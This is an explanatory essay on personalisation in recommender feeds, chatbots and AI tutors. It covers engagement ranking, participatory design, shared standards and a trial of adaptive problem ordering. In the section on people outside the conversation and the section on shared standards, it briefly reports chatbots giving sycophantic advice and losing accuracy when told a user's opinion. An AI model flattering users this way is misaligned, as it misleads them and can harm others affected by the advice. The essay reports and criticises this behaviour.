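A tutor largely avoids this difficulty because the syllabus sets the goal, even if the student's feelings about a topic such as unit conversions change. A feed's designers have to choose which of the user's changing preferences to serve, or leave that to be determined by the engagement formula.

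### The cost in personal data

Ranking by engagement already requires a detailed record of what each person clicks, watches and ignores. Several of the proposed remedies would need even more data. Anwar and colleagues' method uses ratings as well as choices, and it has to estimate how much the user gets out of her life away from the platform, for which they suggest brief surveys. A profile that separates what someone values from what tempts her also records her weaknesses, and she may mind a leak of it more than a leak of her viewing history.

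Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply a similar idea to restaurants and outings. Under one of their rules, the system suggests a place only if it is nearly as good as the user's best option, after subtracting the cost of getting there. This requires her location, her tastes and an estimate of what an hour of her time is worth in dollars. The system raises the hourly figure by 5% if she dislikes a distant place that should have suited her, and lowers it by 3% if she is happy after a long trip. That figure could reveal a good deal about her income. Uğurel and Yabe acknowledge that the estimates rely on data that users "may be unwilling to share".

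Penalising a recommender for shifting users' tastes has a similar drawback. It requires a model that forecasts how different recommendations will change users' preferences, and a company that wanted to change those preferences could use the same forecasts.

Some remedies need no user profile. An item's quality score, for example, can be the same for every viewer. In the two-selves model, a break reminder gives the reflective self a chance to leave and makes little difference to someone who still wants to stay. These measures are cruder because they can't account for what each person would otherwise be doing, but they let a company rely less on engagement without collecting more personal data.

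### Can return visits and surveys fill the gap?

Companies have better evidence than session length, such as retention, which measures whether people keep coming back. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit reveals more than a long session. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, accepts that higher retention should reflect a greater benefit to consumers, but makes no precise claims about how much they gain.

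Engagement ranking does bring people back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Several of the platforms had run long experiments that gave some users a mostly chronological feed, and those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to return. In one 2020 experiment, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

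That still wouldn't distinguish feed A from feed B for the user in the example, because she comes back to both. It works better across many users. Somebody whose time is worth 4.5 would gain 1 from feed A but would never open feed B. If the company switched from A to B, it would lose the people whose time is worth more, while those who stayed would spend longer on the feed. The company would notice the loss only if it counted the people who had left, as Kleinberg and colleagues recommend.

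Retention also responds slowly to changes in feed quality. Cunningham and colleagues describe a group of Facebook users whose feeds had fewer safeguards against clickbait and other poor material. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted trashy videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Platforms typically test a change for a week or two before launching it, and in both cases a test that short would have favoured the worse feed.

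Measuring engagement over a longer period helps with content that is hard to stop consuming, but not with shifting tastes. When a system is trained to bring people back for years, changing what they want becomes worthwhile, because their new tastes have time to increase retention. A user who returns every day for more conspiracy theories scores very well on retention.

The other option is to ask people. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items, such as whether a post was worth the user's time. Since few people answer, companies train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and real answers, so the predictions explain roughly 4% of the variation. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), an account of building a news recommender for research,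 reports very few responses to weekly surveys even though the team kept them short. Answers can also be misleading. Anwar and colleagues assume that temptation affects ratings too, though less than it affects choices. The converted Bob would say he was delighted with his feed.

Weak evidence can still be useful. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that adding quality scores and survey answers to engagement ranking raises retention more than engagement ranking alone. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small number of surveys to check the engagement data. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the material is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming, and the company should stop trying to lengthen sessions. Effects on people's overall satisfaction or well-being are harder to establish, because changes to a feed seldom produce effects large enough for an ordinary experiment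 to detect. This makes it difficult to prove that a feed harms people, and equally difficult for a company to show that it benefits them.

### When engagement serves a good end

A student can't learn infusion rates without practising, and an app she never opens will teach her nothing. Luis von Ahn, who created the language app Duolingo, has argued for making learning as addictive as social media, because both compete for attention on the same phone. He admits there is a trade-off between teaching people and keeping them on the app.

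Anwar and colleagues' simulations support him only when the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less enriching. In that case, ranking by clicks left users better off than ranking by ratings or by enrichment. Ranking purely by temptation did too, because it kept people away from something worse. When the alternatives were more enriching, click ranking did harm. Twenty extra minutes of drills are probably a gain for a student who would otherwise have been scrolling, but probably a loss for one who would have been asleep.

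As with feed B, practice time can rise without benefiting the user. In the earlier knowledge tracing example, three correct answers in a row took the student past the mastery threshold of 0.95. If the designers raised the threshold to 0.995, she would need four. Practice would increase by a third, and the usage figures would improve whether or not she learned anything from the extra problem.

A school can check the extra practice against exam results, so it can encourage engagement without treating it as the goal. That is harder for a general chatbot, whose users want different things. Shirali gives the example of a student who benefits from a long conversation and an engineer who wants a quick answer. If both use the chatbot for half an hour, the company can't tell from the time alone that it has served only one of them well.

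## The case for users as designers

If a company can't tell from half an hour of chatting whether it has served the student or the engineer, it could let them choose. The student could ask for long explanations and the engineer for short ones. Researchers in several fields have argued for decades that people should shape the systems that adapt to them, though they disagree about how far this should go. Some want better settings, while others want users to help decide whether to have the system at all.

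### Factories, spreadsheets and teachable machines

Participatory design, in which future users help to design a system, began in Scandinavian workplaces. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to do its own research on the computers that employers were bringing into factories. In *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn, a founder of the movement, recalls that researchers were meant to investigate while local unions commented. The unions couldn't apply the findings, so workers took over the research. They chose the problems and met at least twice a week to study them, with the researchers' help. The project led to a national agreement in 1975 that required employers to explain planned computer systems early, in language non-specialists could follow.

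At a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, Sweden, managers wanted to use a system called ISA-KLAR to break each job into tiny steps, such as crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. Union representatives sat on the planning groups, but the groups never discussed how the shop would plan its work in future. In 1976 the union set up its own group of 14 people, advised by outside researchers. The group reported that workers lost much of their time looking for tools and spare parts, and demanded a halt to ISA-KLAR until the two sides reached an agreement. Management accepted. Repair workers then designed an alternative in which everyone would learn every task and teams would plan their own work.

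This kind of participation mostly ends when the system is finished. In *End-User Development* (2006), Lieberman, Paternó and colleagues argued that users' needs change too quickly for this to be enough, and that people who aren't professional programmers should be able to create, modify or extend software as they use it. Spreadsheets, e-mail filters and recorded macros already let them do some of this. Choosing from a menu barely counts, because the designers have fixed the options in advance.

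Interactive machine teaching applies a similar idea to systems that learn. Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Teaching*, wanted many more people to be able to teach machines, not only experts in machine learning. *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences* (Feng, Koo and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The user plans what the system should learn, collects examples and explains which of their features matter, then reviews the system's predictions on new cases and corrects them. A nursing student might pick ten posts about hospital staffing, explain that she wants figures rather than insults, and correct the feed when it promotes a rant. The paid raters who help to train chatbots also give feedback, but only on the answers they are shown, and they don't choose what the system should learn.

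### What designers don't know

One argument for involving users is that they know things designers don't. In Denver in the late 1960s, city planners assumed that poor residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed consumer education classes. The residents explained that the storekeepers also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit institutions.

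Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words. In UTOPIA, an early 1980s project on newspaper production, print workers got little from the researchers' data-flow diagrams. They contributed far more once they could lay out pages on mock-ups, with paper boxes standing in for a mouse and a laser printer. *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) describes a later project, Florence, that built software for nurses. The software had to fit the way each ward organised its work, which an outside designer could hardly have guessed.

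A beginner often can't tell what she is missing, which limits what she can contribute to decisions about what she should learn. But she knows that she practises on a bus and panics when she is timed.

### A right to a say

Ehn starts from the democratic ideal that everyone should have an equal part in decisions about their own life, and extends it to the workplace. On this argument, the Örebro mechanics deserved a say in ISA-KLAR even if they had nothing to teach its designers. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) calls this a normative reason for participation, as opposed to an instrumental one such as getting a better product.

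The right seems strongest where people can't opt out of a system. A student whose school requires a particular tutor has a better claim than someone trying out a recipe app. The right also extends to people who never use the system but are affected by it. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, for example, criticise UTOPIA for supporting skilled print workers at the expense of others in the same trade, including the women who typed up journalists' copy.

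### A stated wish and a click

The remaining argument is that behaviour is incomplete evidence of what users want. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argue in *Behaviorism is Not Enough* that behaviour shows what someone chooses now, but not what she would have to choose to become fitter or better informed. A click also doesn't show why someone chose an item.

People already try to tell recommendation systems what they want through their behaviour. Feng and colleagues cite studies of Facebook users who kept visiting the profiles of friends they wanted to see more of, and of TikTok users who tried to help videos spread by replaying them, though they had already understood them. These users weren't sure it worked, and some felt manipulative doing it. Telling the system in a sentence what they wanted would be easier and clearer.

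A system that relied on users' stated wishes wouldn't always be more accurate. The researcher who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned it unwatched had stated a wish too. But a stated wish gives the system information that clicks leave out, and the user can correct it.

These arguments don't all require the same amount of user control. A good interview may be enough to collect what users know, and a working settings page may be enough to record their wishes. Only the argument from rights requires that users can sometimes overrule the designers.

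### Your own copy and everyone's

A student who mutes a topic on X changes her own feed, but not the weights X uses to rank posts for everyone. A company could offer many such controls and still make every important decision itself. Delgado and colleagues note a longstanding worry that methods built around individual preferences can distract from collective goods and from who holds power.

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) provides the usual measure for the shared system. It ranks forms of participation in American programmes for poor neighbourhoods by how much power they gave residents. The right-hand column applies its eight rungs to an invented tutoring company.

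| Rung | What the people in charge do | Example with a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Use a powerless committee for publicity | The company prints student advisers' names in its brochure |
| 2. Therapy | Treat the people as the problem | Students who complain get a class on trusting AI |
| 3. Informing | Explain, without inviting a reply | The company publishes its pass mark |
| 4. Consultation | Ask for opinions, but promise nothing | It runs a student survey |
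| 5. Placation | Take advice, but keep the decision | Two students join a board of twelve |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate and share decisions | It can't change the pass mark without the student council's agreement |
| 7. Delegated power | Give the people the deciding voice on some matters | Students hold most seats on the committee for hints |
| 8. Citizen control | Hand over the running of the programme | A student co-operative runs the tutor |

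Arnstein called the first two rungs non-participation and the next three tokenism. Consultation can be a useful step, but she considered it a sham without other forms of participation. It can also produce misleading answers. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them had answered without knowing their options. Arnstein suggested that playgrounds might have ranked lower if the mothers had known that free health insurance was possible.

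Most AI projects offer users only the lower levels of participation. *The Right to AI* (2025) classes users as informed or consulted at best, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) counts surveys and transparency reports as tokenism unless people also get enforceable rights. By that standard, X's publication of its ranking weights counts only as informing users. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research projects that described themselves as participatory. All 80 let people shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the system's purpose, and only eight let them influence the underlying model. None let them decide against using AI. Of the 68 that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

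Partnership requires money as well as goodwill. In Philadelphia, residents won five of the eleven seats on the planning committee, payment of $7 a meeting, and a contract worth more than $20,000 a month, which paid for their own organisers and planners.

### Effort, and who has time for it

Participation is tiring. Some residents Arnstein described went to three to five meetings a week, and one woman complained that when the surveyor called, "my washing doesn't get done that day". Settings are less work, but Feng and colleagues report that users often don't know they exist or find them a nuisance to keep up to date. Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Pilot*, call the later work of clearing out old rules "preference debt".

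Lieberman and colleagues propose a "gentle slope", on which a small change takes little effort and a bigger one takes proportionately more. Explicit controls can also be combined with inference, and Feng and colleagues cite research in which most users preferred a mixture of the two. For shared systems, representatives can do most of the design work, as the union's group did in Örebro.

The effort asked of users is harder to justify when it falls unevenly. People with free time and technical confidence will get systems that suit them, and will also dominate decisions about other people's systems. A government review of the American programmes found that participants tended to be upwardly mobile workers, not the unemployed or the young. In 74 of Delgado and colleagues' 80 projects, the project leaders chose who took part, sometimes by asking people who were easy to reach.

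Supporters reply that this is a reason to pay and train participants. The Örebro union demanded both training and funds for its own investigations, and wanted their cost counted as part of the investment in new technology. For personal settings, Lieberman and colleagues suggest shared collections of changes that less skilled users can borrow. These measures would help, although people with two jobs may still not attend meetings.

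### Can users be trusted with the controls?

Users can choose settings as impulsively as they scroll. A tired student, for example, might ask her AI tutor for easier work and regret it when she takes the exam.

A user can choose her settings when she is calm, before temptation arises, which gives her considered preferences more influence than they have in a feed that learns from her clicks at midnight. Platforms aren't necessarily more far-sighted than users, since they often judge a change after a week or two. And if people have a right to run their own lives, that right must cover some bad decisions, though this argument holds only when the person who decides also bears the consequences.

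### Participation as cover

A company can also use participation to make its decisions look fair. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation washing". They point out that people already take part in AI on a huge scale by labelling images, solving the puzzles websites use to block bots, and supplying location data to Google Maps. Much of this work is unpaid, and people often do it without meaningful consent. Consultation is usually brief, and it becomes less useful as the company sells the product in places where it never consulted anyone. Long-term partnership aimed at justice is rarer, and it is hard to reconcile with a business that wants to grow without its costs growing to match.

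Some participation resembles Arnstein's second rung. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) cites a review that found many projects that tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. Personal controls can also be a sham. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that controls can make people more satisfied even when the controls do nothing, so a company could raise its ratings by adding a slider that has no effect.

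Sloane and colleagues want companies that involve people to ask for consent, offer a way out and pay for the work. They also want consultation to fit the setting, and partnerships that claim to pursue justice to be genuine and lasting. One researcher interviewed by Delgado and colleagues defended a more modest standard, saying that participation often meant two hours but was still better than nothing. That is plausible if the aim is to learn something, since a consultation was enough to change the plan in Denver. If the aim is to give people their due, two hours may be worse than nothing, because the company can then say that it consulted them. A simple check is whether participants ever stopped something the company wanted to do, as they did in Örebro.

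### Who should set the tutor?

A nursing school that requires its students to use an AI tutor could let each student set the tutor's tone, pace, hints and pass mark. Trials of such settings are hard to find, so for now the school has to decide based on the arguments for and against offering them.

The student should choose the tutor's tone. She knows whether jokes put her off, and hardly anyone else suffers if she chooses badly. The one limit is that even a gentle tutor must tell her when a dose is wrong.

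The student should also decide when and for how long she practises, because she knows her shifts and how tired she is. But the tutor's estimate of how many problems she needs on infusion rates is probably better than hers. Verghis and colleagues suggest in *Beyond personalization* that learners could negotiate with a system through learning contracts. Here, the tutor could propose a number of problems, and the student could ask for an early test instead.

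Hints are trickier because they affect the tutor's estimate of what she knows. In the earlier knowledge tracing example, she had a 20% chance of guessing correctly and needed three correct answers to pass 0.95. If generous hints raise that chance to 50%, three correct answers should take the estimate only to 0.84, and she needs five to pass 0.95. The tutor would move her on too soon if it ignored the hints, but would penalise her for checking her method if it counted every hint as a mistake. The school could let her take as many hints as she likes while practising, but count only unaided answers towards mastery.

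She shouldn't be able to lower the pass mark. If she cut it from 0.95 to 0.70, she could pass with a single correct answer, and there would still be a 29% chance that she hadn't mastered the skill. She would do two fewer problems, but a patient would bear much of the risk. Her wish may be sincere, but it isn't evidence about what is safe. She could still set a higher mark, and if she were learning Italian for a holiday, she could set it wherever she liked. Lieberman and colleagues suggest something similar for software in general, where the system preserves certain properties and users change the rest.

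Students could still help set the minimum pass mark for everyone. They might know, for instance, that the tutor fails people for typing a comma instead of a decimal point, which is a reason to give them seats on the committee that sets the mark. Because the school has power over them, there is also reason to give them votes. But if students held most of the seats, the committee could repeat UTOPIA's mistake, because patients have more to lose from a low pass mark than students do.

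## The case for shared standards

A patient relies on her nurse having passed an exam whose pass mark the nurse could not lower. Defenders of shared standards think that much else should also be the same for every user, including facts, some of the news and the limits on what a chatbot will do. Their reasons differ, and some apply to many more cases than others.

### Facts and certificates

A chatbot can explain a safe dose with a worked example for one student and a formula for another, but if it gives them different doses for the same patient, at least one dose is wrong.

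*Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) reports that telling models about a user's preferences sometimes made their answers less accurate, even on multiple-choice questions. Even without personalisation, a user's stated opinion lowered the accuracy of nine models on philosophy questions by about 14 percentage points on average, according to *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026). The drop was about as large when the models were personalised.

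A shared standard for facts has to cover what an answer leaves out. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, would keep accuracy the same for everyone but let style and emphasis vary. A chatbot could follow that rule and still mislead through emphasis. If it tells one patient only how often a drug works, and her sister only about the side effects, every sentence may be true, yet the two could reach opposite conclusions about taking it.

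Qualifications need a common standard for a different reason. An employer relies on a certificate without knowing how its holder earned it. Suppose half of a school's students must reach an estimated mastery of 0.95 to pass, and the rest choose a pass mark of 0.75. If they all just pass and the estimates are right, the employer can expect 85% of certificate holders to have the skill. The students who met the higher mark lose out because the employer can't tell them apart from the others. Exam conditions can still vary. The school can print the paper in larger type for a student with poor eyesight, unless the exam certifies that students can read small type, such as the label on a vial.

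### The Daily Me

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for common standards on behalf of citizens. In 1995, Nicholas Negroponte of MIT predicted a "Daily Me", a news service whose readers choose every component in advance. Sunstein's *Democracy and the Internet* (2001) extends this idea to a hypothetical system in which everyone has complete control over what they see. One person watches only football, another follows only news about Chicago, and a third hears only from people who share her politics. Sunstein thinks their democracy would work worse, even though they all get what they want.

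Sunstein argues that people in a diverse society should come across material they wouldn't have chosen, and that most citizens should have a range of experiences in common. Newspapers and the evening news provided both. A reader looking for something else might notice a story about Germany, and the lead item gave millions of people the same thing to talk about. He compares these outlets to streets and parks, which American governments must keep open to speakers, so passers-by meet protesters they might have preferred to avoid.

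He worries about polarisation as well as ignorance of other people's views. When like-minded people discuss a subject, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of what they already thought, because they mostly hear arguments for their own side and adjust their positions to look good to the group. People who think taxes are too high, for example, come away in favour of large and immediate cuts.

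*#Republic* (Sunstein, 2018) extended the argument to algorithms that build a Daily Me for people who never asked for one. The argument therefore counts against feeds that users design as well as feeds that infer what they like. Better controls wouldn't answer it, because users could use them to filter out unfamiliar views more thoroughly. Sunstein doesn't want governments to force people to view particular material, and he presents his central claims as ideals for a democracy. How far feeds have divided people is an empirical question.

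Some early critics thought Sunstein was exaggerating. Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, replied that common experience comes mostly from daily life, including illness, weekends, public holidays and a fairly uniform school curriculum. Jacobs, in *Different Media*, pointed out that Yahoo, AOL and MSN each reached more than 45% of the internet audience in March 2001, and that these sites worked much like newspapers. Chander, in *Whose Republic?*, a review of his 2001 book *Republic.com*, added that web filters matched keywords and couldn't recognise sarcasm or a political viewpoint.

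The two technical objections are weaker now that language models can recognise a viewpoint and large platforms rank posts separately for each person. Schudson's reply holds up better, but it depends more on the school curriculum, which adaptive tutors could also make less uniform.

### People outside the conversation

When a student asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her flatmate, the advice also affects the flatmate, who cannot give her side. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic advice, which flatters the user or agrees too readily, made people less inclined to act helpfully in such conflicts. If the student likes that advice, neither her behaviour nor her stated wishes would reveal the harm.

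Kirk and colleagues connect this concern with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which would let people personalise a chatbot as they please as long as they harm nobody else. The principle is easy to apply to a choice of tone but harder to apply to news, because someone who filters out every story about hospitals still votes on hospital funding, which affects other people.

Somebody also has to notice the harm. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that advertising regulators have long relied on complaints, which mostly come from people who aren't themselves at risk. A financial adviser might report a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher might report a fashion advert that plays on teenagers' insecurities. This works with a printed newspaper because every reader sees the same adverts. Online, the scheme's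 adverts may reach only people in financial difficulty, so the adviser never sees them.

Milano and colleagues call this loss of shared context epistemic fragmentation. If a company shows a sexist car advert only to people who agree with the stereotype, it will receive few complaints. Omissions are even harder to detect, because a woman who never sees adverts for well-paid jobs doesn't know that other people do. Telling each user why she sees a particular advert wouldn't reveal that pattern.

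A regulator who finds an advert can examine it as a fixed object, but a personalised chatbot writes something new each time. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, objects that auditors usually test a model with no user history, even though a personalised model's behaviour changes with each user's history. Auditors who find no problems on a blank account may learn little about an account with six months of conversations.

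This is a reason to set common limits that auditors can test against and to let auditors see what different users receive, but not to give everyone the same answer.

### Personalisation within bounds

Kirk and colleagues take these dangers seriously but still want personalised chatbots within limits. They began by listing what such chatbots might do for users and society.

| | Possible benefits | Possible risks |
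|---|---|---|
| For the individual | Fewer prompts, more useful answers, respect for her values, more control, a feeling that the chatbot understands her | Unpaid effort, dependency, stronger biases, profiling, treating the chatbot as a person, loss of privacy |
| For society | Better access for neglected groups, more viewpoints represented, wider participation, higher productivity | Unequal access, polarisation, malicious use, lost jobs, environmental costs |

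Many benefits and risks of personalisation have the same cause. People enjoy talking to a chatbot that seems to understand them, so they may tell it more than is wise. A chatbot that fits their values does not impose a stranger's assumptions on them, but it may also stop challenging their own. If millions of people use chatbots like this, society may become more divided.

Unequal access to personalised chatbots could hurt poorer people in two opposite ways. If the chatbots are very good, those who can't afford them will miss out. If they are a cheap substitute for a doctor or lawyer, poorer people may have to rely on them while richer people keep the human expert. Kirk and colleagues' list of benefits and risks is informed speculation and doesn't rank its entries by likelihood or severity, so it can't show whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

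To manage the risks, Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers of rules in *Personalisation within bounds*.

| Tier | Who sets it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Immutable restrictions | States, through law, which the model's provider must build in | No terrorist content, child abuse material or threats of violence |
| 2. Optional restrictions and requirements | The model's provider, or a company that builds an application on it | Follow a house style, or give several views on legalising cannabis |
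| 3. Tailored requirements | The user | Tone, length, reading level |

No tier can override the one above it. Suppose a nursing school builds a tutor on a company's model. The law forbids the model to threaten anyone, the school requires the tutor to correct every wrong dose, and the student decides whether it makes jokes. The student can't switch off the corrections, and the school can't permit threats. Kirk and colleagues also say the chatbot should mostly refuse a request that breaks a first-tier rule, but if a request breaks a second-tier rule, it could answer with a warning or an offer of support.

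The first tier covers very little of what a chatbot writes. Much bad moral advice and many false statements are legal, so they fall under the second tier, where companies decide what to allow based on their ethics, their community's norms or their profits. One company might let users create a far-right chatbot while another allows only centrist views. Kirk and colleagues admit that they have no complete set of principles for deciding which rule belongs in which tier. They also assume that providers will act in good faith or that regulators will make them. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly available model without the limits.

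Gârbacea suggests a principle that would fill part of this gap. Features that mainly affect the user, such as tone and format, can vary freely. Accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm must be the same for everyone. Topics that involve people's values, which include most of what people disagree about, fall in between. A system may tailor its answers on these topics only with safeguards such as transparency and user control.

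### Whose standard is it?

A standard that applies to everyone still reflects particular people's preferences. Gârbacea imagines that 60% of the people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer directness and 40% prefer careful qualifications. Training on their combined ratings produces a direct chatbot, which suits the 40% badly. If opinion splits the same way on formality and on length, and the three preferences are unrelated, the chatbot would match all three preferences of only 22% of people (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). With five such preferences, the share falls to 8%.

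Gârbacea also appeals to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because developers combine scores instead of rankings. Still, any way of combining preferences favours somebody.

Kirk and colleagues use the phrase "tyranny of the crowdworker" for the influence of the few people, mostly in the United States, who are paid to rate a chatbot's answers. The term overstates the raters' power, since they follow the company's guidelines. The effects go beyond style. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that more training on human feedback gave a model more polarised views on gun rights and immigration.

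*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares the advice of four chatbots with the norms of an online advice community. The chatbots departed from those norms by default but could follow them when prompted to. This suggests that their developers' training shaped the default and lack of ability doesn't fully explain it. However, the four were inexpensive models, and the community's norms were unusually uniform.

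Chander makes a similar complaint about the shared media that Sunstein values. For minorities, he writes, newspapers and television offered a "Daily Them", which was mostly about the majority and often distorted everyone else. Minorities have less reason to regret the decline of a common culture that ignored them. Sunstein found Israel's former policy of a single television channel troubling, but suggested that it helped democracy by giving people the same issues to discuss. Chander wonders whether Muslim and Christian Israelis thought the channel had picked the right issues.

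Cha argues that auditors who try to protect an ethnic minority by setting one standard of harm for the whole group overlook disagreements within it. One user may like a chatbot's suggestions of food from her culture while another finds them reductive, and the first may change her mind later. Cha exempts slurs and explicit stereotypes, which nearly everyone agrees are harmful. But Cha doesn't think each user should have to teach the system what offends her, because the people it serves worst would do the most work and give up the most privacy.

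All this refutes any claim that a chatbot's default settings are neutral. It weakens the case for a common drug dose or a common exam much less, because evidence can show that a dose is wrong or a question unfair, and the correction then benefits everyone. It may also be a better reason to let more people set the standard than to abandon it. If a chatbot's default is a Western wedding, personalisation helps the couple in Jaipur but leaves the default unchanged for everyone else.

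### Different routes to the same destination

One compromise is to personalise how something is taught but keep the required result the same for everyone. Mastery learning works this way, and so does the nursing tutor, which sets different practice problems for students who will sit the same exam. People broadly agree on what a nurse must be able to do, and an examiner can test for it without knowing how she learned. The compromise also suits factual questions, since a system can explain a drug dose in different ways without changing the dose.

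Even in teaching, the material pupils use to reach a goal can matter for its own sake. If a literature tutor picks a different novel for each pupil, they may all learn to write the same kind of essay, but they will have no book in common to discuss. Students learning about infusion rates will not miss having shared examples to discuss.

The compromise starts to fail with moral advice. Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether to leave a job abroad to look after a sick father. One grew up believing that this is a child's duty, and the other thinks no parent should ask for it. People disagree about what the right decision is, so if the chatbot aims for that, a fixed answer would impose the developer's morality on both. If it aims instead for a decision the user feels happy with, it can succeed by telling each of them what they already believe, which could leave the father worse off.

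The chatbot could instead follow a fixed procedure. It could get the medical facts right, ask what the father wants, and give the best argument against whatever the user is leaning towards. Kirk and colleagues' example of requiring several viewpoints on cannabis is a similar rule. The procedure isn't neutral either, since someone who thinks duty settles the matter may resent having it treated as an open question. But people with different moral views could agree on a procedure more easily than on an answer.

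Personalised news can be equally accurate for everyone while the choice of stories varies. The nursing student reads about hospital staffing and her neighbour reads about taxes. Both may be well informed, yet they would struggle to discuss a budget that raises taxes to pay for nurses. Setting a shared standard for news would mean deciding what every citizen should know, which is what Sunstein and Chander disagree about.

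A platform could show everyone the same few stories at the top of the feed, like the lead items on the evening news, and tailor the rest. That would create some common experience with little loss to each user. Editors would still have to choose the stories, and Chander's objection would apply to their choices unless the groups that the old media neglected had a say.

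## Does adapting to the learner improve learning?

Giving students different practice for the same exam makes sense only if it enables more of them to pass. Two questions are easy to confuse: whether students learn more with an AI tutor, and whether they learn more because the tutor adapts to each of them.

Suppose a nursing school gives half its students an adaptive tutor and the other half a textbook, and the students with the tutor do better in the exam. The tutor may have helped by picking the right problems for each student, but it also gave them hints, instant feedback and perhaps a reason to practise more, which a non-adaptive tutor could have done too. To find out what adapting adds, the school would have to give everybody the same tutor and let it adapt for only half of them, which few trials of AI tutors do.

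### Same tutor, different order

Chung and colleagues tested this in their Python course in Taipei, using the program that estimates how much effort a student puts into problems and then picks the difficulty of the next one. Between February and June 2025, students at ten high schools watched recorded lectures and worked through ten modules, usually with 15 practice problems each. All students had the same lectures, problem bank and chatbot, which held back answers until a student had made an effort. The researchers randomly assigned half of the students to the adaptive order and half to a fixed order from easy to hard. At the end, everyone took a written exam at school without devices, and outside graders marked it.

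Students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 56th percentile. Their average mark was about 35.5, compared with about 31.8 for the other students. The estimate is imprecise, and a true gain anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.28 SD would fit the data.

These figures cover 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. Another 94 never took the exam, and the researchers removed 29 from one classroom for cheating, which they attributed to a misunderstanding of the exam instructions. The other 154 were final-year students who took a faster version of the course. Because of technical delays, the adaptive program did not work for them until a month in, about halfway through their course.

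Leaving out the final-year students is reasonable, because a program that runs only half of the time is unlikely to have much effect. But the researchers cite the plan they registered before the trial for the other two exclusions and not for this one. With the final-year students included, the gain falls to about 0.11 SD and is no longer significant at the 5% level. The exclusions probably didn't favour either group, because each lost about 26% of its students.

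Beginners gained the most, at 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing, though the difference between the two groups narrowly misses statistical significance. This pattern would make sense if experienced students can cope with any order, including a fixed one. The gain was also larger at less selective schools (0.17 SD) than at more selective ones (0.04 SD), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

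All the participants in the trial had volunteered for a course that could strengthen their university applications. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, notes that many were highly motivated and had highly educated parents. We therefore can't learn much from the trial about students who are behind and don't want to be there.

### Better problems or more practice?

Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent about three minutes longer on each. According to The Hechinger Report, the adaptive group practised for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less for the other group. Chung and colleagues write that the gains came without any increase in instruction time. This is true of the lectures, but the adaptive group practised for roughly twice as long.

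When the researchers analysed why scores were higher, the extra time and the extra attempts each accounted for nearly all of the gain. They don't call this proof that more practice raised scores, because they couldn't assign practice time at random and some of the link may reflect students who were keener to begin with.

If the extra time did cause the gain, the adaptive order may have kept students interested by giving them problems at the right level. It may also just have given them harder problems sooner, and those take longer to solve. The adaptive group did get harder problems on average. In the researchers' simulations, the fixed order had nine easy problems followed by two at each higher level, for an average difficulty of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 3. The adaptive method averaged 2.7. If the real course was similar, a teacher might have got some of the same benefit by cutting most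 of the easy problems for everyone.

Chung and colleagues argue against this explanation using data from their pilot study, in which some students got problems of random difficulty. Harder problems did not significantly raise scores overall. They seemed to help only students with some experience of Python, and such students gained nothing in the main trial. The argument is reasonable, but the analysis covered only 28 students, too few to rule much out. A third group in the main trial, given a fixed but harder sequence of problems, would have been a much better test.

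A school may not care which explanation is right, as long as its students practise for an hour instead of half an hour. The answer matters more for the claim that software can work out what each student needs. The trial supports a weaker claim, that this program's choices were better than one particular fixed order.

### Six to nine months of schooling

Chung and colleagues describe the 0.15 SD gain from a five-month course as equivalent to as much as six to nine months of schooling. They divided the gain by what students in high-performing countries gain in a year, which a World Bank framework puts at 0.20 to 0.30 SD.

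The conversion is weak because the yearly figures come from tests of broad skills such as literacy, which improve slowly, while the Python exam covered what the students had just studied. In Anania and Burke's experiments from the 1980s, children in the mastery classes were more than one SD ahead after three weeks, which would equal at least three years of schooling by the same conversion.

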